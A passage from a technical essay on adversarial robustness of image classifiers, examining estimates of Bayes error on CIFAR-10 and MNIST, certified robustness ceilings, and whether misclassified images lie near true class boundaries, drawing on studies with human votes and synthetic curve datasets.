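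A better way of measuring distance would not easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance that always puts images of the same class closer together than images of different classes is as hard as classifying perfectly, because one could then label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. In their ImageNet example, a change of a certain Euclidean length can replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is invisible.

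These digits show what the limits allow, which isn't necessarily what a standard attack produces. Most of them are probably off-manifold too, since Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain them. The true posterior is undefined for off-manifold digits, so human judgement has to replace it.

#### People looking at attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that kept 73.71% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, could change each pixel by up to 8/255. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 then classified the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the network. The three people also classified the unmodified versions.

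The raters were right on about 64% of the attacked images, and their accuracy was 25% lower than on the unmodified ones. Bartoldson and colleagues called an image invalid unless two of the four raters, or one confident rater, had recognised the original class. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, or 7.3% of the whole test set. For 39% of those, most raters chose the same wrong class as the network, which suggests that the attack had produced a picture of another class. The rest did not clearly show any class. So the attack seems to have changed the class in slightly under 3% of test images and made it unrecognisable in about another 4%.

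Bartoldson and colleagues had also extrapolated from networks of different sizes, and predicted that accuracy under this attack would level off near 90% however much computing power went into training. If people would recognise every attacked image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. The researchers take the match as a sign that invalid images cause the limit. It is weak evidence at best, because there were only three human raters, all from the research team, and they must have misread some of the unmodified images as well. The attack also targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate people would be under an attack designed to fool them.

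In the study, at least one rater confidently recognised the original class, or two recognised it at all, in 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the network misclassified. So about 72% of the errors are probably errors under the true-label definition too. Removing the other 727 images as invalid raises the network's accuracy under attack only from 73.7% to 79.5%.

The share of invalid images is probably lower for ordinary networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on ordinary networks misled people only when they had little time to look, whereas attacks on networks trained to be robust could mislead people even with extra time. Most noise has little effect on a robust network's output, so an attacker has to alter something that people also rely on.

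## How much real image classes overlap

Counting labels in an ordinary dataset doesn't reveal the Bayes error, which depends on how often the same image comes with different labels. Each image usually appears only once, so the count would give a Bayes error of zero even if the classes overlap heavily. An appendix to *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* states a theorem that the Bayes error is positive only if some image can occur with two labels.

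The error rates of accurate classifiers give an upper limit on how much error overlap causes. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, cite a network with a test error of 0.21% on MNIST, so overlap can explain at most about 21 errors in 10,000 of those digits. On CIFAR-10, one of the networks that Fawzi and colleagues attacked had an error rate of 3.9%, so overlap can explain less than half of the 8.0% error rate of Malinin and Gales's standard network. To find out how far below these limits the lowest possible error rate is, researchers need information that the dataset doesn't contain.

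### Counting human votes

One source of extra information is to ask many people about each image. Peterson and colleagues did this in 2019 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and published the 47 to 63 votes per image as CIFAR-10H. If $v_{ic}$ is the share of voters who chose class $c$ for image $i$, the estimated Bayes error is

$$\hat\beta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(1-\max_c v_{ic}\Big).$$

Ishida and colleagues analysed the two-class version, which averages the smaller of the two vote shares. If the shares equalled the true posterior, the estimate would be correct on average, and with 10,000 images it would have at least a 95% chance of being within 0.7 percentage points of the truth. The calculation uses only the votes, so the number of pixels doesn't matter.

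Having too few voters makes the estimate too low. Suppose an image is a toss-up between two labels. Fifty voters will rarely split exactly 25 to 25, and the smaller share will average about 44% instead of 50%. With one voter it is always zero, which is the same problem ordinary datasets have. *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves that this bias is never upward and that it shrinks quickly when most images are clear. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 50 votes per image, its upper bound on the bias is 0.28 percentage points, compared with almost 56 for the earlier bound by Ishida and colleagues.

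Both calculations assume that people vote according to the true posterior, but apparently people don't. In the two-class version, where the classifier only has to tell animals from vehicles, a Vision Transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) had a test error of 0.05%, or five images in 10,000. The Bayes error estimated from the raw votes was higher. Ishida and colleagues had concluded that such networks may have reached the Bayes error or may soon reach it, and noted that a classifier that seems to beat it may have overfitted the test set.

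Ushio and colleagues blame the votes instead. The creators of CIFAR-10 found their pictures by searching the internet for the name of a class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and had people remove the mislabelled ones. So the label in effect describes the full-size picture, while the voters for CIFAR-10H saw only the shrunken one, which explains why they were unsure. Shrinking the pictures needn't have made the labels themselves uncertain, though, because the Vision Transformer also saw only the small versions and almost always got the label right. The pixels must contain information that people couldn't use, so their disagreement partly reflects the limits of human eyesight.

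Careless votes also raise the estimate. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* cites conflicting votes on more than a third of CIFAR-10 images as a sign that real labels are uncertain. But if every picture were perfectly clear and each voter clicked on a wrong class 1% of the time, about 39% of images with 50 votes would still have at least one wrong vote. Those votes would raise the estimated Bayes error for ten classes from zero to 1%.

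Ushio and colleagues correct the votes by comparing them with the labels in the dataset. Their preferred method, isotonic calibration, sorts the images by the share of votes for "animal". It then replaces these shares with new numbers that never decrease along the list and fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. If nearly all the images with a 70% vote for "animal" are animals, their new value will be close to 100%. The method only requires that people rank the images correctly, so it still works if they are consistently too hesitant. On CIFAR-10, the corrected estimates were far lower than the raw estimate and much more plausible.

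But matching the recorded frequencies isn't enough. If half of all images show animals, giving every image a value of 50% matches them perfectly, but the estimated Bayes error is then 50% even if the classes don't overlap at all. To compare correction methods, Ushio and colleagues used a test called FeeBee, which adds random errors to the labels and checks whether the estimate rises as it should. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most datasets. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.003, and beta calibration, a popular alternative, scored 0.024 (lower is better). The theoretical guarantee is still weak for such small quantities. Its error term shrinks only with the cube root of the number of images, and for 10,000 images it is 4.6 percentage points multiplied by an unknown constant.

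The animal-or-vehicle task also leaves out the most likely overlaps, such as those between cats and dogs. For all ten classes, *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* uses the uncorrected votes and estimates Bayes errors between 3.1% and 5.2% for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. These estimates are probably too high, for the reasons above.

### Generative models and similar images

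Theisen and colleagues avoid human voters by using generative models whose probabilities they can compute. A normalizing flow is a network that turns points from a bell curve into images by an invertible transformation. Because such a transformation leaves the Bayes error unchanged, the generated images have the same Bayes error as the bell curves the model started from. For two equally common classes whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, it is

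$$\beta=\Phi(-\Delta/2).$$

With more classes, a computer can find the value numerically. The result is accurate for the generated images but not necessarily for the real ones. If the model blurs two classes together, the estimate will be too high. If it doesn't learn the rare ambiguous pictures, the estimate will be too low. The estimate is also never exactly zero, because bell curves always overlap slightly, even if the real classes don't.

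Zhang and colleagues instead assume that similar images have similar label probabilities. For each image $x_i$ they take a weighted average of the labels of all the other images, in which the nearest ones count most:

$$\hat p(c\mid x_i)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i}\mathbb 1[y_j=c]\,s(x_j,x_i)}{\sum_{j\ne i}s(x_j,x_i)},\qquad s(x,x')=e^{-\|x-x'\|^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

They then inserted these probabilities into the formula for the Bayes error. For examples described by a single number, the estimate was 14.26% and the true value was 14.27%. For CIFAR-10 the estimate was 5.65%, which can't be right, because a network they trained on the same dataset had a test error of 4.88%.

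The width $\sigma$ probably explains the difference. If it is large, the average includes images from the far side of the class boundary, and clear images look ambiguous. If it is small, few images are near enough to count. The error bound that Zhang and colleagues prove contains both effects,

$$C_2\,\sigma^2+\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma^{d}}},$$

where $n$ is the number of images, $d$ the number of dimensions, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Halving $\sigma$ without increasing the second term takes $2^d$ times as many images, which is already 34 million times as many for $d=25$. For photographs, Zhang and colleagues measure similarity between the features that a neural network computes rather than between pixels. This brings pictures of similar things closer together, but it makes the estimate depend on the network. If the network discards details that distinguish two classes, the estimate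 will be too high.

### Ambiguous pictures, wrong labels and pictures of several things

Even a perfect estimate of the Bayes error would combine errors in the labels with ambiguity in the images. Ushio and colleagues describe a source with two classes that share no images, in which a random fraction $\nu$ of the labels (less than half) is wrong. Its Bayes error is $\nu$, although every image clearly belongs to one class. Correcting the labels would reduce the Bayes error to zero. It wouldn't help with a scrawl that could be a "4" or a "9", which only more information about what the writer meant could resolve.

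Some photographs show objects from several classes. A picture of a desk may also show a keyboard, a mug and a monitor, all of which are ImageNet classes. The dataset accepts only one answer, so the classifier has to predict which object the labeller chose. A sharper picture wouldn't reduce this uncertainty, but accepting any of the correct answers would remove it. Conventions cause similar trouble when people agree about what a picture shows but not about whether a van counts as a car or a truck.

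Of these cases, only the ambiguous scrawl is an example of what Malinin and Gales describe, where two classes overlap on the data manifold. The Bayes error includes all of the cases, so it overstates this kind of overlap.

Datasets rarely contain the same image with two different labels. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found one such pair among the 73,257 training images of SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, and three in Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes. The labels alone can't show whether a pair results from a mistake, a picture with two objects or real ambiguity. Ambiguity could still be common even though these pairs are rare, because two different photographs will almost never match pixel for pixel.

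### A ceiling on robustness

No classifier can be both accurate and consistent around images that are close to another class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) tries to calculate how much accuracy is lost as a result. A network's certified robust accuracy is the share of images for which the network is proven to give the original label to the image and every permitted altered version of it.

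This requirement gives each image's label to its whole neighbourhood. Near a class boundary, the neighbourhoods of images from different classes overlap, so the same point receives conflicting labels. To model this, the paper spreads every image evenly over its neighbourhood, which blurs the distribution of each class. Blurring can't reduce the Bayes error, because the largest of several averages is never greater than the average of the largest values. In an artificial problem with two classes shaped like interlocking half-moons, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%.

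The lowest possible error rate under attack must also include the images near the place where the best answer changes. If $q$ is the blurred distribution and $B$ is the strip of points within the permitted distance of such a change, the paper's formula is

$$\zeta=\int_B q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{outside }B}\Big(1-\max_k q(k\mid x)\Big)q(x)\,dx .$$

The first term counts every image in the strip as a failure, and the second adds the ordinary unavoidable errors elsewhere. Certified accuracy can be at most $1-\zeta$. For the half-moons, this limit is 85.72%, and a network trained for certified robustness reached 84.24%.

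The formula is slightly wrong, as the two bell curves from earlier show. For changes of up to 0.5, it gives an error rate of 31.6%, and thus an accuracy ceiling of 68.4%. But the Bayes classifier exceeds that ceiling, classifying 69.1% of images correctly under the same attack. The formula weights failures by the blurred distribution, although the classifier receives images from the original one. Using the original distribution and its posterior gives the correct error rate of 30.9%.

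This is a small discrepancy, and the idea that nearby classes limit robustness is sound. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* proves that the highest achievable robust accuracy rises if a classifier may give a different answer for a small share of an image's neighbours. In the bell-curve example, allowing a different answer for 10% of the neighbours lowers the Bayes classifier's error rate from 30.9% to 27.4%.

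#### The estimate for CIFAR-10

For real images, the calculation needs a probability distribution for each class. The 2024 paper uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth bump on every known image of a class and adds the bumps together:

$$\hat p(x\mid c)=\frac1{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}K_h(x-x_i).$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of images in the class and $h$ is the width of the bump $K_h$. The paper finds that no classifier can have a certified accuracy above 67.49% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel can change by up to 2/255. The best certified results rose from 53.89% in 2017 to only 62.84% in 2023, and the paper suggests that this limit may explain the slow progress.

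The width of the bumps largely determines the result. Suppose each of two classes contains one known image, and the two images differ by 0.2 in a single pixel value. The estimated Bayes error is less than one in a million with a bell-shaped bump of width 0.02, and 31% with a width of 0.2. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, and 50,000 images are far too few to determine a density in that many dimensions. The paper doesn't report the width. Its separate estimate of the ordinary Bayes error, 3.1 to 5.2%, comes from human votes, so most of the 32.5 points between the ceiling and perfect accuracy depend on the bumps.

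A network trained by Bartoldson and colleagues also seems to break the ceiling, which is supposed to hold for every classifier, whether or not anyone can certify it. The network kept 73.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks of up to 8/255, four times the size that the ceiling allows for. An attack can miss errors, so the 73.7% isn't a guarantee. But for the ceiling to be correct, more than 6% of the test images would have to survive AutoAttack at 8/255 and still have an undiscovered error within 2/255, which seems very unlikely.

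### How far apart differently labelled images are

Yang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring the distance from each image in the datasets to the closest training image with a different label. They defined distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the smallest distances they found, next to the size of change that researchers usually allow in attacks.

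| Dataset | Smallest distance, two training images | Smallest distance, test and training image | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The figures leave out the duplicates and a few very noisy images. In every dataset, the smallest distance between two differently labelled images is more than twice the attack size, so their neighbourhoods never overlap.

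Yang and colleagues prove that if a gap separated the classes across all images the source can produce, a perfectly accurate and robust classifier would exist. Like the classifier Pal and colleagues construct, it relies on this gap. It assigns each input to the class containing the nearest image, so changing an image by less than half the gap can't alter its answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict in image classification, and that the conflict seen in practice comes from current training methods.

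Their networks were far from this ideal. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on pixel attacks withstood them on about 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, narrowed such gaps. On SVHN, it raised one network's accuracy under attack from 58.1% to 63.2%. The gap alone doesn't prove that the classes are separate, because a network can also memorise training images whose labels are uncertain.

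Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples and not the underlying distribution. This limitation matters more than they suggest, because samples in a space with thousands of dimensions are far apart whether or not their classes overlap. Suppose a dataset had 50,000 images of pure noise, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 1 and every label decided by a coin toss. The Bayes error would be 50%, the worst possible for two classes. Yet almost certainly every pair of images would differ by more than 0.9 in at least one of the 3,072 pixel values, so by this measure the noise would be four times better separated than CIFAR-10.

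Images of the same class are often far apart too. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts the measured separation but points out that an image may be closer to an image of another class than to those of its own. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would misclassify such an image. The robust classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof avoids this error only because it is defined using every image that each class can contain.

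An image can also be closer to a picture that people would assign to another class than to any known image of that class. Changes of up to 0.3 were enough for Tramèr and colleagues' program to turn 21% of MNIST digits into what people saw as a different digit, though 0.3 is less than half the smallest distance between MNIST images of different classes (0.737). The altered pictures weren't in the dataset, and many may lie off the data manifold.

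Robustness depends on more than the distance between classes. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compares versions of MNIST that were smoothed, reduced to black and white, or rescaled. Among versions with the same average distance between classes, accuracy under attack ranged from 91.3% to 98.6%.

### Whether both results can be right

The two studies can't both describe the distribution that produced CIFAR-10. If differently labelled images were always at least 0.212 apart, spreading each by 2/255, or 0.008, would create no overlap, and the ceiling would be 100%. The 2024 paper replies that some Bayes error is inevitable because taking and compressing photographs always loses information, and it cites the conflicting votes in CIFAR-10H. That is a good reason to doubt that the classes are perfectly separate, but it doesn't support a ceiling as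 low as 67.49%.

The human votes suggest a much higher one. A change of 2/255 is practically invisible, so people should vote almost the same way before and after it. If such a change is enough to switch an image's most popular label, the votes for that image must already be close to a tie. At least about half of the voters then disagree with the winning label, however the tie is broken. With an average disagreement of 5.2% or less, at most about 10% of images can be this close to a tie.

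The same reasoning limits the total loss. A classifier that always gives the most popular label makes the ordinary unavoidable errors and, at worst, also fails on every image close to a tie. Counting near-ties as complete failures at most doubles their contribution to the Bayes error, so the total is at most about twice 5.2%. Overlap should therefore still allow nearly 90% accuracy at this attack size, even though the votes seem to exaggerate the ambiguity. The calculation doesn't depend on the width of a bump or the distance between samples, but it does treat the votes as the true posterior.

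Both studies therefore support weaker conclusions than they claim. Some CIFAR-10 images probably have uncertain labels, which makes perfect robustness impossible. But there are too few such images to explain why the best certified networks fail on more than a third of images, so most of those failures must come from the training methods or the difficulty of proving robustness.

The lowest possible error may be much higher outside these datasets. Yang and colleagues suggest that pictures of dogs that look like cats may exist but are mostly missing from standard datasets, which are quite clean. The people who checked CIFAR-10 for wrong labels probably also removed some ambiguous pictures. Ishida and colleagues expect a higher Bayes error for medical images, where even trained technologists can disagree about the correct label.

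## Do the errors lie near class boundaries?

Malinin and Gales also claim that natural adversarial examples lie near the boundaries between classes. Their sketch of the data manifold uses a single green line for both the boundaries a network has learned and the boundaries between the classes, although the two are different. The examples lie near the learned boundaries by definition, but only measurement can show whether they lie near the class boundaries.

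### The model's boundary and the true one

If a classifier gives different labels to an image and a neighbour at distance $\delta$, the label must switch somewhere on the straight line between them, so both images lie within $\delta$ of the model's decision boundary. If the images belong to separate pieces of the manifold, the switch may happen in the gap between them. This bound holds for every natural adversarial example, whatever caused the error.

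A classifier's errors don't always lie along its decision boundaries, although Malinin and Gales write that they all must. For example, a classifier that answers "minus" to everything has no decision boundary, yet it is wrong on half of the images from the two bell curves.

The errors of trained networks tend to lie near the networks' own decision boundaries. In experiments that included Fashion-MNIST, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found misclassified images significantly closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones. During training, the boundary moves towards misclassified images and eventually passes many of them, so the network then classifies them correctly. A misclassified image's distance from the network's boundary therefore partly reflects how far training has progressed, and doesn't show where the classes themselves meet.

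*Dynamics to decision* (2026) points out that an image with two equally probable labels is not on the true class boundary if a third label is more probable. For example, an image that is "3" or "5" with probability 10% each and "8" with probability 80% is not on the boundary between "3" and "5". The paper also gives conditions under which a network's probabilities equal the true posterior, so that the network's boundary matches the true one. The network must be able to represent the best solution, and training must reach the lowest possible loss over the whole distribution, which no finite training set guarantees.

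### Where the best possible classifier goes wrong

The claim that errors lie near class boundaries is easy to prove for the Bayes classifier if "near" refers to probabilities. This classifier's chance of error on an image $x$ is $1-\max_c p(c\mid x)$.

At the true class boundary, two labels tie for the highest probability. That probability is at most one half, so the chance of error is at least one half. Away from the boundary, let $m$ be the gap between the two highest posterior probabilities. The chance of error is exactly $(1-m)/2$ with two classes, and between $(1-m)/2$ and $(1-m)(K-1)/K$ with $K$ classes. In both cases it falls to zero as $m$ approaches 1.

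The errors are also near the boundary in distance if the gap widens quickly. For the two bell curves it does, and the chance of error at distance $t$ from the boundary is $1/(1+e^{2t})$. The table shows the result for the Bayes classifier.

| Distance from the boundary | Share of all images within it | Share of all errors within it | Error rate within it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 14.5% | 47.5% |
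| 0.5 | 24.2% | 57.9% | 38.0% |
| 1 | 47.7% | 85.7% | 28.5% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 99.1% | 18.7% |

About 86% of the errors lie within distance 1 of the boundary, compared with only 48% of the images. The classifier still classifies most of the images within that distance correctly.

No such clustering appears when labelling mistakes fall on images at random, as in an earlier example.

#### The Tsybakov margin condition

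Statisticians often describe the amount of ambiguity near a boundary with the Tsybakov margin condition. For two classes, let $\eta(x)$ be the true posterior of "plus". The condition requires that, for some constants $C$ and $\alpha>0$ and every $t>0$,

$$P\big(|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\le t\big)\le C\,t^{\alpha}.$$

The left-hand side is the share of images whose labels are within $t$ of a tie. A large $\alpha$ means this share shrinks quickly as $t$ gets smaller, so near-ties are rare. For the bell curves, 9.8% of images are within 0.1 of a tie and 4.9% are within 0.05. Halving $t$ halves the share, so $\alpha=1$. Suggala and colleagues use a different margin condition, which limits how many images lie within a given distance of the boundary.

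The Tsybakov condition helps to locate the errors of an imperfect classifier. Where a classifier $f$ disagrees with the Bayes classifier $f^*$, its chance of error is higher by $2|\eta(x)-\tfrac12|$. Its excess risk, which is its error rate minus the Bayes error, is therefore

$$\mathcal E_0(f)=2\,\mathbb E\big[\,|\eta(X)-\tfrac12|\;\mathbf 1\{f(X)\ne f^*(X)\}\big].$$

Disagreeing with the Bayes classifier adds much less to the error rate when an image is a near-tie than when it is clear. The classifier that switches at 0.5 instead of 0 disagrees with the Bayes classifier on 12.1% of images, but its error rate is only 2.9 points higher.

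The formula also limits mistakes on clear images. Images whose labels are at least $t$ away from a tie, and on which the classifier disagrees with the Bayes classifier, make up at most a fraction $\mathcal E_0(f)/(2t)$ of all images. If the excess risk is one percentage point, at most 1.25% of all images can have a best label with a probability of 90% or more and still get the less probable label from the classifier. Adding the near-ties that the margin condition allows gives

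$$P(f\ne f^*)\le C\,t^{\alpha}+\frac{\mathcal E_0(f)}{2t}$$

for any $t$. For the misplaced boundary, the best choice of $t$ gives a limit of 24%, twice the actual figure.

Most of a network's errors could still lie far from the true boundary. If the Bayes error is 0.1% and the network's error rate is 1.1%, the excess risk of one percentage point accounts for ten elevenths of its errors, and all of these could be on images whose class is clear. The theory is less informative about where a trained network's errors lie when the classes overlap less.

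#### What an attacker adds

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove a similar result for a classifier under attack. They use the fixed-label definition and compare the error rate under attack with the ordinary Bayes error. Call the difference $\mathcal E_r(f)$, where $r$ is the largest change the attacker can make. Let $B_r(f)$ be the share of images that have a differently labelled neighbour within $r$. Then

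$$\tfrac12\big(\mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f)\big)\ \le\ \mathcal E_r(f)\ \le\ \mathcal E_0(f)+B_r(f).$$

The proof treats each image separately. If all the neighbours get the same label, the attacker can't change the answer, and the image contributes only its ordinary excess risk. If both labels occur among the neighbours, the attacker can always produce a wrong answer. The Bayes classifier would be wrong at most half the time on such an image, so the excess lies between one half and 1, a range that produces the factor of two.

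For the bell curves and changes of up to 0.5, the Bayes classifier has $\mathcal E_0=0$ and $B_r=24.2\%$, so its excess under attack must be between 12.1% and 24.2%. The actual excess is 15.0%.

In the theorem, $B_r$ measures closeness to the classifier's own boundary, so the result does not confirm that errors under attack happen near the true class boundaries. It would also hold for a network whose boundary was in completely the wrong place.

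Another part of Zhang, Peng and Yang's argument does concern the true boundary. Suppose the best label changes from "minus" to "plus" for a short stretch of width $h$ and then changes back. If a classifier keeps the stretch, images near its ends are exposed to attack, which adds error proportional to the attack size $r$. If it ignores the stretch, it gets the stretch wrong, which adds error proportional to $h^{\beta+1}$, where $\beta$ measures how smoothly the posterior changes. With $\beta=1$, ignoring the stretch is better whenever $h$ is below roughly $\sqrt r$. For $r=0.01$ this threshold is 0.1, or ten times the attack size, apart from constant factors. The most robust classifier therefore makes some errors near true class boundaries that the Bayes classifier would avoid.

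The conflict between accuracy and robustness may be slight in practice. In one example, requiring the best ordinary accuracy raises the excess error under attack by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$ for $n$ training examples, which is about 1.8 for a million examples. The analysis assumes that the data fill the whole input space, so it would apply to coordinates on a data manifold but not directly to pixels.

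### A test with computer-drawn curves

Measuring an error's distance to the true class boundary requires a dataset where the boundary is known and images can cross it. The spheres in Gilmer and colleagues' dataset don't touch, and Stutz and colleagues searched within one class at a time in their main experiments. Kindermans and Staats (2022) therefore made a new dataset, Squiggles, for *When adversarial examples are excusable*. Each image shows a curve, and the task is to tell whether the curve crosses itself.

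In the version they analysed, 1,200 latent numbers determine the curve. A program computes 100 points along it, checks whether the lines joining them cross, and draws the points as a grey image of 60 by 60 pixels. Anyone can bend a curve slightly by changing the latent numbers and then recompute the correct label.

Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a common image classifier, on 66 million curves without repeating any. It reached 98.75% accuracy on new curves. They then estimated how far each test image was from the true class boundary. They used a gradient attack to change the image's latent numbers, and the program then recomputed the label. They tried nine limits on the total length of the change, from 0.01875 to 4.8, and recorded the smallest limit at which the true label changed.

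About 6% of ordinary images were within 0.01875 of the boundary, compared with 53% of misclassified ones. With an overall error rate of 1.25%, this implies that the network was wrong on about 11% of images that close to the boundary and 0.6% of the rest. Many of the misclassified curves cross themselves in places that are hard to spot.

The distances are upper bounds, because the attack may miss a shorter route to the other class. The attack chose its direction using the gradients of another network, which Kindermans and Staats had trained on a different family of curves, so the network under study is less likely to have distorted the measurement of its own errors. The method can't distinguish distances below 0.01875, the smallest limit they tried. An image may also look closer to the other class than its measured distance in latent space suggests, because two similar pictures can have very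 different latent numbers, even though a small latent change always produces a similar picture.

#### Attacks along the manifold and away from it

The same latent changes can be used as on-manifold attacks. Changes of size 0.075 were the most effective, reducing accuracy to 94.8%, measured against the recomputed labels. The resulting errors were closer to the true boundary than typical images but further from it than ordinary test errors. Kindermans and Staats explain this with Fawzi and colleagues' geometric argument. If the test errors lie near the boundary, the correctly classified images from which an attack can reach those errors lie a little further from it.

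Larger latent attacks were less effective, partly because they often turned a difficult curve into an easy one. But an attacker allowed to make a large change can also make a small one, so the worst-case accuracy at those larger sizes is at most 94.8%. A better search would probably find more errors.

Pixel attacks, by contrast, caused errors almost everywhere. A change of total length 0.15, which is very hard to see, reduced accuracy to 12.86%, and the images that fooled the classifier were about as far from the true boundary as ordinary images. This difference in location is more informative than the difference in accuracy, which doesn't measure how much safer the manifold is because the limits of 0.075 and 0.15 apply to different spaces.

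Kindermans and Staats then trained a network on curves with random noise added to every pixel, which in effect thickened the manifold. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%, and the remaining errors lay near the true boundary, much like ordinary test errors.

#### What the curves imply about the cause

These results support the claim that errors lie near class boundaries, but not Malinin and Gales's explanation for it. A program computes the label from the curve, so the two classes hardly overlap, though a few images may be ambiguous because they show the points without the lines that join them. Doubling the resolution to 120 by 120 pixels raised accuracy to 99.59%, so most of the errors didn't come from ambiguity in the curves. A network can make most of its errors near the true boundary simply because small differences are hard to learn or to see.

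Accuracy also rose with the amount of training data, from 89.35% with about 33,000 images to 97.95% with about two million. Kindermans and Staats didn't measure where the errors lay in these cases, but they estimate that only 6% of images lie within 0.01875 of the boundary, and the network trained on 33,000 images misclassified 10.65%. Even if it had misclassified every image that close to the boundary, those images would account for only 56% of its errors. If it had misclassified half of them, as a coin toss would, they would account for 28%.

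The 66 million curves are about 55 times the number of training images in ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The clustering that Kindermans and Staats found may therefore be typical only of networks trained on far more data than usual.

### Images that people find ambiguous

For photographs, nobody can compute the distance to the true class boundary, but human votes give an indication of which images are close to a tie. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used the votes in CIFAR-10H to define the label uncertainty of an image with recorded label $c$:

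$$u(x)=1-p(c\mid x)+\max_{c'\ne c}p(c'\mid x).$$

An image's score is 0 if everyone agrees with its recorded label, 1 if another label is equally popular, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. An image with 70% of votes for its recorded label and 30% for another scores 0.6. More than 80% of the test images score below 0.1.

Zhang and Evans compared this average with the average for images that adversarially trained networks get wrong. For the leading networks of the time, the misclassified images had an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, against less than 0.1 for all test images. These networks were more likely to misclassify images that people find ambiguous.

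But 0.23 is much closer to 0 than to 1. Since the scores can't be negative, an average of 0.23 means that at most 23% of the misclassified images score 1 or more. For at least 77% of them, the recorded label was the voters' most popular choice. The votes also seem to make CIFAR-10 look more ambiguous than it is, so the share of errors near a true tie may be even lower.

Among the networks that Zhang and Evans trained themselves, the average label uncertainty of the errors rose as accuracy improved, which fits the results for the curves. A weak network misclassifies many clear images, and as it improves, ambiguous images make up a larger share of its remaining errors.

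#### A consequence for the geometric limits

The location of errors also matters for the limits on robustness that follow from geometry. The set of errors that affects the fewest other images can be one that no sensible training method would produce. Zhang and Evans show that for two bell-shaped classes, this set lies at the far end of one class, well away from the boundary. In the bell-curve example, a classifier with this set of errors and an error rate of 1% would misclassify every image with $x$ below about −3.05, where "minus" is the right answer 99.8% of the time.

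Zhang and Evans therefore considered only sets of errors with an average label uncertainty of at least 0.17. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255 and an ordinary error rate of at least 8%, this lowered the estimated limit on accuracy under attack from 90% to about 82%. The best network in their comparison reached 66%. The new limit is more realistic, but the 0.17 threshold comes from the errors of existing networks. A future network whose errors have lower label uncertainty could exceed the limit.

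#### Do people disagree where networks switch?

A more direct test is to generate images on a network's decision boundary and ask people what they see. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, did this with handwritten digits generated by a diffusion model. Some images made one network assign equal probabilities to two digits, and others made two networks confidently disagree. After excluding participants who failed attention checks, they had 116,715 answers from 246 people for 19,943 images.

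More than half of the images produced clear disagreement. In about 80% of cases, at least four fifths of the answers named one or both of the two intended digits. But each image had only about six answers, and Wei and colleagues counted an image as balanced between two digits if each digit got at least 10% of the answers, so a single dissenting answer, which could be a slip, was enough.

They also checked whether a network's uncertainty predicted people's disagreement. For a VGG network, the rank correlation was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers (1 would mean that both put the images in the same order). All the images came from near some network's boundary, which may have lowered the first figure by leaving little variation in the network's uncertainty. The rise after training shows that the images did differ in how ambiguous they were, and that a network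 could learn to recognise this. Before the extra training, the network's boundary evidently ran through clear digits as well as ambiguous ones.

Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, measured how far classifiers' boundaries lie from people's. They blended the text descriptions "a duck" and "a rabbit" in different proportions and used a diffusion model to generate 300 pictures from the blends. People and eight ImageNet classifiers then labelled the pictures as duck or rabbit. People switched answers close to an even blend, while most of the classifiers already favoured "rabbit" at blends where people still saw a duck. In a second experiment, with elephants and rabbits, people were again less biased than the classifiers, though the classifiers' bias was smaller than in the first.

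Between the two switching points, a classifier gives the answer that most people reject. These errors lie near the boundary that people draw, but a better-placed decision boundary would avoid them. However, the pictures may not resemble real photographs, and there is no particular reason to treat the midpoint between two text descriptions as the true boundary.

### Images steered between two classes

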